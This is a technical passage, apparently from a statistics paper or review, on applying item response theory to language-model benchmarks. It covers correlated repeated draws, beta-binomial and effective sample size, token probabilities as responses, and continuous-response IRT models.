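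Simecek and colleagues describe κ in two incompatible ways. They first say that a small κ means passes in the same cell agree less than independent coin flips would, but later conclude from the fits that repeated passes are more correlated than the binomial model allows. The formula for ρ supports the second description. Their ELPD comparison also cannot show whether the correlation comes from lasting interactions or from conditions that the four passes shared.

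### More draws or more items

Whether extra draws are worth collecting depends on the size of the interactions. Suppose that the item difficulties are known, every discrimination is 1, and all J items are near p = 0.5 for the respondent. The share of positive answers in a cell has a chance variance of 1/(4T). Near p = 0.5, a change of 0.01 in the probability corresponds to about 0.04 in log-odds, so on the log-odds scale the chance variance is 16/(4T) = 4/T. The interaction adds a variance of its own, v, which is the same for any number of draws. Each item therefore gives an estimate of θ with variance of about v + 4/T. Averaging over the items gives

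Var(θ) ≈ (v + 4/T)/J

With v = 0.25, a typical interaction is half a unit of log-odds, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.62. An evaluator who can afford 1,000 calls to the respondent then faces these options:

| Items | Draws per item | Standard error of θ | Standard error if v is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.170 | 0.063 |

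Under the binomial model, the three designs have the same precision. With interactions, spreading the calls over more items gives better precision, and 100 items cannot bring the standard error below 0.05 however many draws each item gets. Matching the first row's precision with 100 items would take 23 draws per item, or 2,300 calls.

The formula is a first-order approximation, and at small T it slightly overstates the error that a beta-binomial model implies. When p = 0.5, a v of 0.25 corresponds to a κ of roughly 15. The first two standard errors are then 0.063 and 0.079, and the order of the designs stays the same.

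This calculation treats the items as a sample from a larger pool. If the evaluator cares only about these requests, the respondent's departures on them are not sampling error and v drops out. If the scatter came entirely from dependence within batches, the evaluator could keep the 100 items, take the ten draws in ten separate batches, and get the same standard error as from asking 1,000 items once.

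New items also cost money, because someone must write them, check them and estimate their difficulties from other respondents. If a new item costs as much as c draws, the best number of draws per item is √(4c/v), which is 4√c when v = 0.25. For c = 10, that is about 13 draws per item.

### A measured ceiling for code problems

Zhou and colleagues measured how much repeated runs could reduce the error of a benchmark score computed without IRT. They gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs each, mostly at temperature 0.3. LeetCode's judge marked each of the 15,840 programs as pass or fail. The variance of a model's score has the same two parts as in the formula of Zhang and colleagues. The first comes from σ_b², the variance of the pass probabilities across problems, and the second from μ_w, the average within-problem variance of a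 single run. More runs reduce only the second part.

Going from one run to infinitely many reduces the variance of the score by a factor of 1 + μ_w/σ_b², which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. For the median model, unlimited repetition could narrow a confidence interval by only 14%. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, which left little random variation for repetition to remove.

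GPT-4.1, for example, scored 59.6% with the more detailed prompt and had σ_b² = 0.188 and μ_w = 0.055. One run on each of the 99 problems gives a standard error of about 5.0 percentage points, five runs give 4.5, and infinitely many would give 4.4. A single run on each of 495 similar problems would take the same number of calls as five runs on each of the 99, but would reduce the standard error to about 2.2 points.

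Pooling all 495 runs as if they were independent gives the wrong interval. For the median model, it was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99 problems. When Zhou and colleagues resampled whole problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate at the 95% level.

Their ceiling looks far lower than the gain in the IRT calculation, where v = 0.25 would let unlimited draws reduce the variance by a factor of about 16, but the two figures measure different things. Zhou and colleagues' σ_b² includes variation in problem difficulty as well as interactions. In an IRT model with known difficulties, an expected failure on a hard problem is not an error in θ, so only the interaction limits precision. The IRT example also assumes items near p = 0.5, whereas most of the LeetCode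 problems had p near 0 or 1, where more draws add little information about θ. All 16 models attempted the same problems, so a joint analysis could separate shared difficulty from interaction, but Zhou and colleagues estimate the components separately for each model.

The ceiling also changes with temperature, as they point out. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.7, the scores and standard errors that Zhang and colleagues report imply ceilings of about 2.1 on GSM8K, 1.7 on IFEval and 2.8 on MuSR. The ceiling is clearly not always 1.34, though temperature may not explain the whole gap because the tasks differ as well.

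Zhou and colleagues also calculate the best number of runs per problem when new problems cost money. For their benchmark it is roughly 0.53√c, where c is the cost of a new problem measured in runs. Repetition is worthwhile only when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs are optimal only when it costs about 88. They see estimating the two variances as a better reason to repeat, and recommend a pilot with two or three runs to do so. Such a pilot gives a rough answer. With two runs on half the problems, the estimated ceiling missed the value from the other half by 0.25 to 0.27 on average, which is large when the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1.

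### How many draws a set of draws is worth

Survey statisticians use an effective sample size to measure how much information is lost when answers are correlated. In the beta-binomial model, T draws give as much information about the parameters behind the fitted probability p as T/(1 + (T − 1)ρ) independent draws. This number approaches 1/ρ, or κ + 1, as T grows. With κ = 15, ten draws are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones, and no number of draws is equivalent to more than 16. Zhou and colleagues' variance ceiling is also 1/ρ, but their ρ counts ordinary difficulty as part of the correlation.

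Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that repeated sampling added as little information as it did on LeetCode. Seven open models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, though in one condition they could not see the reference. Each model rated each item ten times at temperature 0.7. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

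Those figures apply to estimating a judge's average error rate over items. For estimating what the judge does with one particular item, ten independent draws still count as ten observations. Zhang and Martinez compare items with the same true label but do not give each item its own difficulty parameter, so their ρ mixes difficulty with interaction, and its values cannot be used in a Rasch model. They also took ten ratings in every setting, so, as they note, they could not test whether the same ρ would hold for other numbers of draws.

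Their study does show that a binomial likelihood can fail badly. They used it in a model that treats each item's true label as unknown and estimates the judge's error rates from the ratings alone. Its 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value computed from human labels in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial intervals contained that value in 19 of 21 settings on the balanced set and 12 of 21 on a harder one. This kind of model also has to estimate from the same counts which items are truly positive, so when ρ is unknown it needs at least five ratings per item to be reliably identifiable, compared with two for a Rasch model.

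### Predicting many attempts from few draws

The scatter between items can also be informative. If an agent's probability p of passing a task is 0.9, it will pass all five of five draws 59% of the time, but it has only a 0.2% chance of passing 60 in a row. The raw estimate of p after five passes in five draws is nevertheless 1, which implies that 60 further attempts would all succeed.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, deal with this by fitting a mixture of up to four beta distributions to one system's success probabilities across all its items. They used 104 combinations of language model and benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per item. After fitting the mixture to five of the trials, they predicted the chance that 60 attempts all succeed and a summary of the chance of at least one success over every number of attempts up to 60. Compared with estimates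 from all 80 trials, the mixture's mean error on the science questions was 1.4 percentage points, against 13.7 for the raw shares. On the two sets of mathematics problems, it was 4.8 against 12.9 and 6.6 against 14.8. The raw shares did better on both mathematics sets when the number of attempts to predict was no larger than the number of trials observed.

The mixture does not account for whether an item is hard for other models, so it cannot place respondents and items on a common scale. It also assumes independent draws. If the five trials on a task all ran during an outage, the method would wrongly treat the failures as evidence about the next 60 attempts.

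### Interactions that follow a pattern

An analyst can sometimes model interactions instead of leaving them all in v. The latent space item response model (LSIRM) gives each language model and each item a position on a map, and lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the distance between them:

log-odds = θ − b − distance

Two language models with the same θ can then do well on different items, depending on their positions on the map. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the LSIRM to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, with one scored answer per cell. One answer is enough here because the map uses patterns that recur across many cells. If a group of models does unexpectedly well on the same group of items, chance is an unlikely explanation. A departure confined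 to a single cell leaves no such pattern, so only repeated draws can reveal it.

Items close together on the map often had the same correct answer. In the Navigation task, the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another. Some of the interaction therefore seems to reflect a model's preference for certain answers, which helps it on items where the preferred answer is correct. Luo and colleagues added terms for each model's performance on items with a given correct answer, and compared scores with and without them. Two models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the rankings when the scores excluded these terms.

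In a separate test with 18 open models on four benchmarks, the clustering by correct answer was stronger when the evaluator compared the probabilities of option labels such as A and B than when it compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Some of the scatter that a beta-binomial model would absorb into κ can therefore come from the answer format, and an evaluator may be able to reduce it by changing the format, without taking more draws.

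## Token probabilities as responses: what the number stands for

The binomial and beta-binomial models need counts, and each draw in a count requires a query. When a system exposes next-token probabilities, an evaluator can get a number between 0 and 1 for a cell from a single query. That number equals the cell probability only under fairly strict conditions.

### From token scores to a response

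The evaluator first has to make the answer a single token, usually by labelling the options with letters and asking for only the letter. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, ended each prompt with "Respond only with the letter of the answer".

The evaluator then reads the model's next-token probabilities at a temperature of 1, as *JET* (2026) does to score candidate answers.

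Several tokens can stand for the same option, such as a letter with and without a space before it, so the evaluator adds their probabilities. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) did this for options written as words, counting both "donald" and "Tru" towards Donald Trump.

The evaluator can now keep each option's share of the whole vocabulary, or divide by the options' total so that they sum to one. The choice can change which model looks best. These figures are for three invented language models on one item:

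| Language model | Right letter (share of vocabulary) | Other three letters | All other tokens | Right letter, rescaled across options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Z | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

X ranks first by the right letter's share of probability across the whole vocabulary, but last after rescaling. On the log-odds scale of an IRT model, Y's share is −0.85 and its rescaled value is 2.71. The rescaled log-odds compare the right letter only with the other answer letters. If the analyst uses the share instead, a model that often fails to follow the requested format gets a lower trait value, regardless of how well it can answer the questions. Rescaling removes that penalty, but Z's rescaled value of 0.80 then describes only the 10% of cases in which Z would write an answer letter.

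Suppose the item tests dangerous knowledge, and most of Y's 0.68 is on tokens that begin a refusal. An evaluator would use the 0.94 to measure Y's knowledge and the 0.30 to measure how often Y gives the answer.

The last step is to pick the option that earns credit, which on an ability item is the correct letter. On an attitude item with ordered answers, an analyst who wants a binary response can add the probabilities of "agree" and "strongly agree".

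Some evaluators score the text of each option instead of its letter. *JET* does this by feeding the model the answer and reading the probability of each token given the ones before it. The product of these probabilities shrinks as the text gets longer, so evaluators often correct for length. For their pre-training data, Truong and colleagues take the probability of the correct choice to be the probability of the answer's text, normalised by its number of characters. If they normalise in the usual way, by averaging the log probability over characters, a 20-character answer with probability 0.001 scores 0.71, and a 40-character answer with the same probability scores 0.84. Neither figure is the frequency of any answer, so an IRT model fitted to such numbers describes a different quantity from one fitted to counts.

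### When the number equals the frequency of sampled answers

If a letter has probability 0.60 and the evaluator samples from that same distribution, the letter will come up in 60% of draws in the long run. This is true by construction when five conditions hold:

- The answer is a single token, and the score depends only on that token.
- The draws use the same prompt, including the system message, the order of the options and any words the evaluator has already placed in the reply.
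- The temperature is 1.
- The sampler can pick any token in the vocabulary.
- The model writes no reasoning or other text before the answer.

The letter's probability over the whole vocabulary then equals its frequency among all draws. Its probability rescaled over the options equals its frequency among the draws that give an option. The rescaled probability also equals the frequency among all draws if the software lets the model pick only option tokens.

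Temperature alone can make a large difference. Suppose X's four letters have probabilities of 0.60, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04. The right letter would make up 73% of the sampled options at a temperature of 1 and 95% at a temperature of 0.5.

Many samplers also drop unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps tokens in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold, and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.7, and no other token above 0.12, X could give only its two most probable letters. It would give the right one 83% of the time and would never give an option with probability 0.06.

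*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that token probabilities may closely approximate how often a model gives each answer when the same query is repeated, and limits the claim to single-token answers. Takayama and Shimizu say a direct test would need both kinds of response from the same fixed model, under matched prompts and sampling conditions. Their own two sets of leaderboard records differ systematically, but they come from different protocols.

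*MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, includes a closer match. It compares the accuracy of the letter sampled at temperature 1 with the accuracy of the most probable letter in the same run. These can differ even when every token probability is exact. If the right letter has probability 0.73, it is always the most probable letter, but sampling produces it only 73% of the time. A proper test would compare a letter's probability in each cell with the share of that cell's draws that produced the letter.

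### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The chance of a right answer is then an average over every reasoning text r that the model might produce:

P(right answer) = Σ_r P(r) · P(right answer | r)

The sum has too many terms to compute, so the evaluator has to sample reasoning texts. The answer token's probability after one reasoning text is only one of the conditional probabilities in the sum.

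Suppose that 70% of a model's reasoning texts support the right letter, which then has probability 0.99. The other 30% support a wrong letter, and the right one then has probability 0.01. The cell probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. A token probability read after one reasoning text is either 0.99 or 0.01, so it gives little more information than a single right-or-wrong answer. Averaging such readings over many reasoning texts estimates the cell probability, but in this example the variance is only about 5% lower than if the evaluator had counted right answers.

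The answer depends on the reasoning more in some cells than in others. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes cutting off a reasoning text partway and having the model write the rest again. The new answer is more likely to match the original when the original was right, so the model can still reach different answers from some partial reasoning texts.

An evaluator could turn reasoning off and ask for the answer letter immediately. The token probability would then be valid, but only for the model without reasoning, which is a different respondent from the model with reasoning. Takayama and Shimizu warn that a token probability under one prompt may not equal a reasoning system's chance of reaching the right answer under another.

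Sampling has its own difficulty because software has to find the final answer in a long reply. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that the distribution of answers changes with the rule used to extract them. In one reply, a rule that looked for the last option letter picked up the "C" of a unit in the answer's text. The counts and any comparison with token probabilities therefore depend on the extraction rule.

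### The first token and the written answer

Even models that don't reason at length can put words before the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can make first-token probabilities misleading. The first token may not be an option at all, as in "I believe the answer is A", or it may look like the wrong option, as in "A possible answer could be C". In the second case, the probability of the token "A" overstates how often the model chooses option A, and rescaling doesn't correct this.

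Researchers documented the problem in 2024. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable first token with the written answer in instruction-tuned models, which are models trained to follow instructions. The two often disagreed, even when the prompt required the reply to start with an option letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) measured the effect on accuracy for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects:

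| Model | Accuracy by first token (%) | Accuracy by written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 53.6 |

Gemma ranks last of the four models when scored by first token and second when scored by written answer. Because the scoring method changes the models' order, an IRT analysis can't treat the gap as a shift of the whole scale, as it could if the gap were the same for every model. Mistral's two totals are nearly equal, but its two answers could still have differed on individual questions, since mismatches in opposite directions cancel. All four models are small and old, and newer ones may follow the format better.

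A common remedy is prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the opening words of the reply and reads the next token. Ahnert and colleagues tried this with the words "My answer is". They gave ten open-weight models descriptions of real survey respondents in the United States and Germany and had the models predict each person's answers to political questions. They generated 32 million simulated answers using eight methods.

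The F1 score used here measures agreement with the real answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives every answer option equal weight. Compared with reading the first token of an ordinary reply, prefilling changed the score by −0.02 to +0.07, depending on the survey. Having the model write its choice in a fixed format raised the score by 0.15 to 0.24 on the three surveys about voting and by a statistically insignificant 0.015 on the fourth.

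Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities because of such results. But they compare them with human answers, and a token probability could match a model's own answer frequencies perfectly while predicting people's answers badly. The results matter for researchers who simulate surveys, but they provide little evidence about how well token probabilities measure the models themselves.

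### Option order and labels

The same experiment has more direct evidence on another problem. Ahnert and colleagues presented each question in four ways, with the options as full texts or under letters, and in the original or reversed order. They then measured how well a model's four answers agreed, using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the token-probability methods, the answer was the most probable option. Averages over the surveys, by model size in billions of parameters, were:

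| Method | 1–3 | 7–8 | 32–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, options only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Token after "My answer is", options only | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Choice written in a fixed format | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free reply, which the same model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

These averages leave out results with more than 10% invalid answers. Ahnert and colleagues interpret the low agreement of the token-probability methods as a sign of preferences for particular options, such as whichever one is labeled A.

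The table shows that a token probability is specific to one layout of the item, and that a different layout can give a different answer. It doesn't show that sampling is more stable than reading probabilities. When a model writes its choice in a fixed format, the choice still comes from token probabilities, but later in the reply and after a different instruction. An evaluator could read the probabilities at that point too.

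The usual correction is to rotate the options. Säuberli and colleagues prompted each model four times per item, so that every option appeared once in every position, and averaged the four probabilities. Suppose a model cannot identify the right answer and gives the letter A a probability of 0.97 whichever option is there. In a single prompt, the right answer gets a probability of 0.97 if it is at A and about 0.01 otherwise. The average over the four rotations is 0.25, the rate of blind guessing. This average is also a frequency, but it describes how often the model would answer correctly if the evaluator picked one of the four orders at random before each draw, rather than keeping one order throughout. Repeated answers that are compared with it should therefore be drawn with rotated options too.

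### Which systems report these probabilities

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can read the whole token distribution. Among commercial models, access to token probabilities varies. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for reading the outputs of language models side by side, lists them as available in April 2026 for Google's Gemini models from version 2.0 onward, for OpenAI's models, and for selected open models hosted by Fireworks and Together. It does not list Anthropic's Claude models.

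A provider may be listed even if some of its models do not return probabilities. *MORABLES* obtained probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o but reported that the company's reasoning model o3-mini did not support them. It also listed Claude 3.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini Flash 2.0 as unsupported. Its entry for Gemini conflicts with the later list, so either access changed or the two sources used different routes. Neither source shows which models released since April 2026 return probabilities, so an evaluator has to check each one before planning a study that depends on its probabilities. The models that do return them may also be unrepresentative, with few reasoning models among them.

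Even where access exists, it is partial. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and assigns the remaining probability to an "other" category. MORABLES found that GPT-4o's option letters were consistently among the 20. If the correct letter is missing, its probability is at most that of the twentieth token. For example, if the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0004, the correct letter's probability over the full vocabulary is between 0 and 0.0004. This range is narrow in probability but includes every log-odds value below −7.8.

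These interfaces also report probabilities only along the text the model produced, so an evaluator can't use them to score the full text of an option the model did not write. *JET* requires that kind of scoring.

The reported values can also change when the same question is repeated. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Reproducibility*, using four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of processor. They ran the same questions 50 times, each time alongside other prompts, because the other work on a processor changes the order of its arithmetic and hence the rounding. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01% across the runs, but this overstates their stability because most of those tokens had probabilities near zero. Between about 0.1 and 0.9, the variation was much larger, and it grew with the number of prompts the processor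 handled at once.

The underlying token scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability. Converting them to probabilities shrinks this variation near 0 and 1, because a small change δ in log-odds moves p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.50 moves by 0.025 and one of 0.99 by only 0.001. An IRT model works in log-odds, where both changes are 0.1, so a steady-looking 0.99 may be no more precise than a fluctuating 0.50. Fu and colleagues ran every model on a single processor, and scores from a commercial service that spreads a model over many processors could vary more. Repeating the query a few times gives a rough estimate of the variation.

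### Sharpened probabilities and human item statistics

Researchers often suspect that post-training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, sharpens a model's probabilities by pushing them towards 0 and 1. An answer's probability still equals how often the model gives that answer, because the model samples from the sharpened distribution. Sharpening matters when an analyst interprets the probability as something else, such as a degree of knowledge or the share of people who would choose the answer.

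Säuberli and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could replace the people who try out new test questions, so they compared the models' token probabilities with test-takers' answers. They used 18 instruction-tuned open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and two sets of four-option questions. One set has 549 reading, history and economics items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren. The other has 504 Cambridge reading items for learners of English. Both sets record how often test-takers chose each option.

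Most of the models, especially the largest, put nearly all the probability on one option, while the students' answers were more spread out. This concentration appears related more to model size than to post-training, since the versions without instruction tuning gave very similar results overall. Säuberli and colleagues call the large models overconfident, but some of the concentration may reflect ability. A respondent with a high θ should have a probability near 1 of correctly answering items written for schoolchildren, and the large models got most of the items right.

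To allow for the sharpness, they chose a temperature for each model and group of items that brought the model's probabilities as close as possible to the human ones. They did this on the same data they used for the evaluation, so the results are a best case. Even then, only some very large models did better than a simple baseline, and only on the easiest level of the Cambridge items. The baseline gives the right answer the same fixed probability on every item and splits the rest equally among the wrong answers. The models could often find the right answer but could not predict which wrong answers would tempt people.

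The next test was whether a model gave the right answer a higher probability on items that more people got right. On the easiest Cambridge items the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models. They were generally weaker elsewhere and varied a good deal between school grades.

The last test used NAEP's own IRT parameters. NAEP's model adds a guessing parameter c to the 2PL, as the chance that even a very weak test-taker gets the item right:

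p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a student of average ability (θ = 0) and an item with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.25, this gives p = 0.45. Säuberli and colleagues calculated this expected probability for each item and correlated it with the models' probabilities. The observed share of students who answered correctly correlated with the expected values at close to 1, as it should. The language models' correlations were mostly low, and on some history items for nine- and ten-year-olds they were significantly negative, so those models tended to assign higher probabilities to the right answer on items that children found harder.

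Säuberli and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace people in testing new questions, at least without further training. This does not show that option probabilities are poor measurements of the models themselves, since an item can be easy for every language model and hard for a child. The models' probabilities resembled one another far more than they resembled the human results, so a Rasch model fitted only to these language models could fit well and still give item difficulties that are wrong for students.

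## Item response models for responses between 0 and 1

The binomial model requires a count and a number of draws, but a token probability has neither, and many benchmark tables report only the average of repeated answers. These data require a model for a response q that can take any value from 0 to 1.

Four kinds of item response model can handle responses between 0 and 1. Each can use the 2PL curve to give the expected response μ instead of a probability p.

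These models differ in how much variation they assume in q around μ. This assumption determines how much weight each response gets and how precise the estimate of θ appears.

### A normal distribution on the log-odds

Fumiko Samejima published her continuous response model in 1973. In its usual form, it converts the response to log-odds and adds a normally distributed error with variance σ²:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a(θ − b) + error

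With a = 1, b = 0, σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.85, μ is 0.70, and about two-thirds of responses fall between 0.59 and 0.79. In this model, μ is the median response. The mean is slightly closer to one half, at 0.69.

The error has the same size everywhere on the log-odds scale, so the error in q shrinks quickly as q approaches 0 or 1. The variance of q is roughly σ²[μ(1 − μ)]². With σ = 0.5, a typical error is about 0.12 when μ = 0.5 and 0.005 when μ = 0.99. In Samejima's model, the information about θ is a²/σ² for every θ, so responses near 0.99 are as informative as responses near 0.5, unlike in the binomial model.

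This pattern matches the noise from hardware rounding that Fu and colleagues measured, which is roughly constant on the log-odds scale. But the model cannot be used for responses of exactly 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite.

### Beta distributions

Noel and Dauvier (2007) proposed modeling the response with a beta distribution. Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019) restate the model in *β³-IRT*, where its two parameters are e^((θ − b)/2) and e^(−(θ − b)/2). The mean is then the Rasch curve. When θ = b, both parameters equal 1 and the distribution is flat, so a response of 0.02 is as likely as one of 0.5. This form of the model has no separate parameter for making the responses cluster more tightly.

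Chen and colleagues' own model, β³-IRT, puts θ and b on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives each item a discrimination, a. Its beta parameters are (θ/b)^a and ((1 − θ)/(1 − b))^a, so the distribution is again flat whenever θ = b, for any a. Because a can be negative, a response near 1 fits either a respondent above the difficulty of an item with positive a, or a respondent below the difficulty of an item with negative a. A successor, *β⁴-IRT* (2023), describes β³-IRT as highly non-identifiable, meaning that different parameter values can fit the same data.

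Chen and colleagues present the shapes of their response curves, which need not be logistic, as a main advantage. But the log-odds of their mean response are

a × (log-odds of θ − log-odds of b)

The β³-IRT curve is the 2PL curve with the trait and difficulty converted to log-odds, so its new shapes come only from squeezing the trait axis into the range from 0 to 1. β³-IRT predicted better than a logistic model on data from 33 online courses. The β³-IRT paper credits the new shapes, but both models can produce exactly the same predictions, so the cause must be something else. One possible cause is that the abilities and difficulties were drawn from counts of right and wrong answers for β³-IRT, but from a standard normal distribution for the logistic model.

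The form that Truong and colleagues use keeps the 2PL curve as the mean and adds a precision φ. The beta parameters are φμ and φ(1 − μ), and the variance is

variance of q = μ(1 − μ) / (φ + 1)

A larger φ keeps responses closer to the curve. The beta distribution here describes the recorded response itself, whereas in the beta-binomial model it describes a hidden cell probability.

Beta models of this kind cannot use responses of exactly 0 or 1. The density at those points is usually zero or infinite, depending on the parameters, and either value prevents the model from being fitted.

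### A normal distribution with a binomial-shaped variance

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, use a normal distribution for q itself. Its mean is the Rasch curve and its variance has the shape of the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, multiplied by a constant k:

variance of q = k·μ(1 − μ)

They estimate one k for each combination of dataset and scoring method by dividing the sum of the squared residuals (q − μ)² by the sum of μ(1 − μ). The main part of the information about θ is μ(1 − μ)/k. A binary item with discrimination a provides information a²μ(1 − μ), so k corresponds to 1/a².

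The formula can handle responses of exactly 0 or 1, since a normal density is finite everywhere. However, the model also assigns some probability to impossible responses below 0 or above 1, and this probability grows as μ approaches either limit. With k = 0.1, the chance of a response above 1 is 15% when μ = 0.9 and 37% when μ = 0.99. Balkır and colleagues argue that the shrinking variance near 0 and 1 limits this problem, but it only reduces how far such responses fall outside the range. The model may therefore still estimate θ well, but it would be a poor choice for simulating realistic responses from a strong respondent.

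### Fixing only the mean

Leslie Papke and Jeffrey Wooldridge avoided choosing a distribution at all. In 1996 they published a method for fractions such as the share of employees who join a company pension plan. Takayama and Shimizu apply it to the 2PL. Each response contributes

q ln μ + (1 − q) ln(1 − μ)

to a total that the analyst maximises. For a q of 0 or 1 this is the ordinary log-likelihood of a wrong or right answer. For a q in between it isn't the logarithm of any probability, so statisticians call it a quasi-likelihood. Its slope with respect to θ is a(q − μ), which averages zero at the true θ as long as μ is the correct mean. Exact 0s and 1s need no special treatment.

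With known item parameters, the estimate of θ is the value at which the sum of a(q − μ) over the items is zero. This estimate therefore depends on the responses q only through their average weighted by the discriminations a.

The curvature of a quasi-likelihood does not give valid standard errors, because it treats every response as one right-or-wrong answer. Takayama and Shimizu instead use the observed residuals. For J independent items with known parameters, their method gives

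(standard error of θ)² = J/(J − 1) · Σ a²(q − μ)² / [Σ a²μ(1 − μ)]²

Suppose a respondent answers ten items with a = 1 and b = 0. If five responses are 0.6 and five are 0.8, the estimate of θ is 0.85 and the standard error is 0.16. If five are 0.4 and five are 1.0, the estimate is the same but the standard error is 0.48. The curvature alone would give a standard error of 0.69 in both cases.

Because of this freedom, an analyst cannot calculate how probable a response of 0.2 was, or compare the model with others by predictive density. The standard errors are also reliable only with enough independent units. Benchmarks have plenty of items, which are the units for θ, but usually far fewer respondents, which are the units for an item's difficulty.

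Chen and colleagues fitted their model to their student data using this same criterion, which is called log-loss in machine learning. The beta distribution in their model therefore did not affect the fit, so they could also analyse first attempts, where every response is 0 or 1.

### How many answers one response is worth

The variances of these models can be compared by relating each to the variance of a share of right answers. Under the binomial model, the share of right answers in T draws has variance μ(1 − μ)/T. Setting this equal to k·μ(1 − μ) gives k = 1/T, and setting it equal to μ(1 − μ)/(φ + 1) gives φ = T − 1. A response therefore has the same variance as the share of right answers in ten independent draws when the fitted k is 0.1 or the fitted φ is 9.

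| Model | Variance of q | Answers that one response is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of T binomial draws | μ(1 − μ)/T | T |
| Normal with factor k | k·μ(1 − μ) | 1/k |
| Beta with precision φ | μ(1 − μ)/(φ + 1) | φ + 1 |
| Noel and Dauvier's beta, as restated | the same, with φ = 1/√(μ(1 − μ)) | 3 at μ = 0.5, 11 at μ = 0.99 |
| Samejima | about σ²[μ(1 − μ)]² | about 1/(σ²μ(1 − μ)) |
| Fractional response | not specified | not specified, but the residuals give an estimate |

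In Samejima's model, the number of answers that carry as much information as one response depends strongly on μ. With σ = 0.5, it is about 16 at μ = 0.5, 44 at μ = 0.9 and 400 at μ = 0.99.

The number can't fall below one if the mean is right. Takayama and Shimizu prove this by noting that q² never exceeds q when q is between 0 and 1, so the variance of q can't exceed μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. For scores between 0 and 1, a k clearly above 1 would be a sign that the fitted curve is wrong, though Balkır and colleagues interpret a k above 1 as a sign that the scores are noisier than binary responses.

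The same unit helps in judging simulations. Truong and colleagues simulated probability responses by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the true probability. At μ = 0.5, each response is equivalent to 2,500 single answers. Takayama and Shimizu chose a standard deviation of 0.11 at μ = 0.5, which makes each of their responses equivalent to about 21. Any advantage of probability responses over single answers in these simulations depends heavily on the standard deviation chosen.

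### One response of 0.7 under each model

Suppose a respondent gives a single response of 0.7 to an item with a = 1 and b = 0. For models with an adjustable setting, the values below make this response as informative as ten answers when μ is near 0.7.

| Model | Setting | Estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, 7 right out of 10 | T = 10 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Samejima | σ = 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
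| Beta with precision φ | φ = 9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Noel and Dauvier's beta, as restated | none | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Normal with factor k | k = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Fractional response | none | 0.85 | none from one response |

The beta estimates are lower because a beta model uses the log-odds of the response. When q varies around a mean above one half, its log-odds are on average higher than the log-odds of that mean. A response of 0.7, which has log-odds of 0.85, therefore implies a mean below 0.7, and the gap widens as the precision φ falls. With φ = 2, the beta estimate would be 0.50.

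The error under the normal model is in the other direction. The model's variance depends on θ, and moving μ slightly above 0.7 narrows the distribution and raises its density at 0.7. Matching μ to q alone would give 0.85 here too. These shifts partly cancel across many items of varied difficulty, but they may not when there are few items or nearly all the items are easy.

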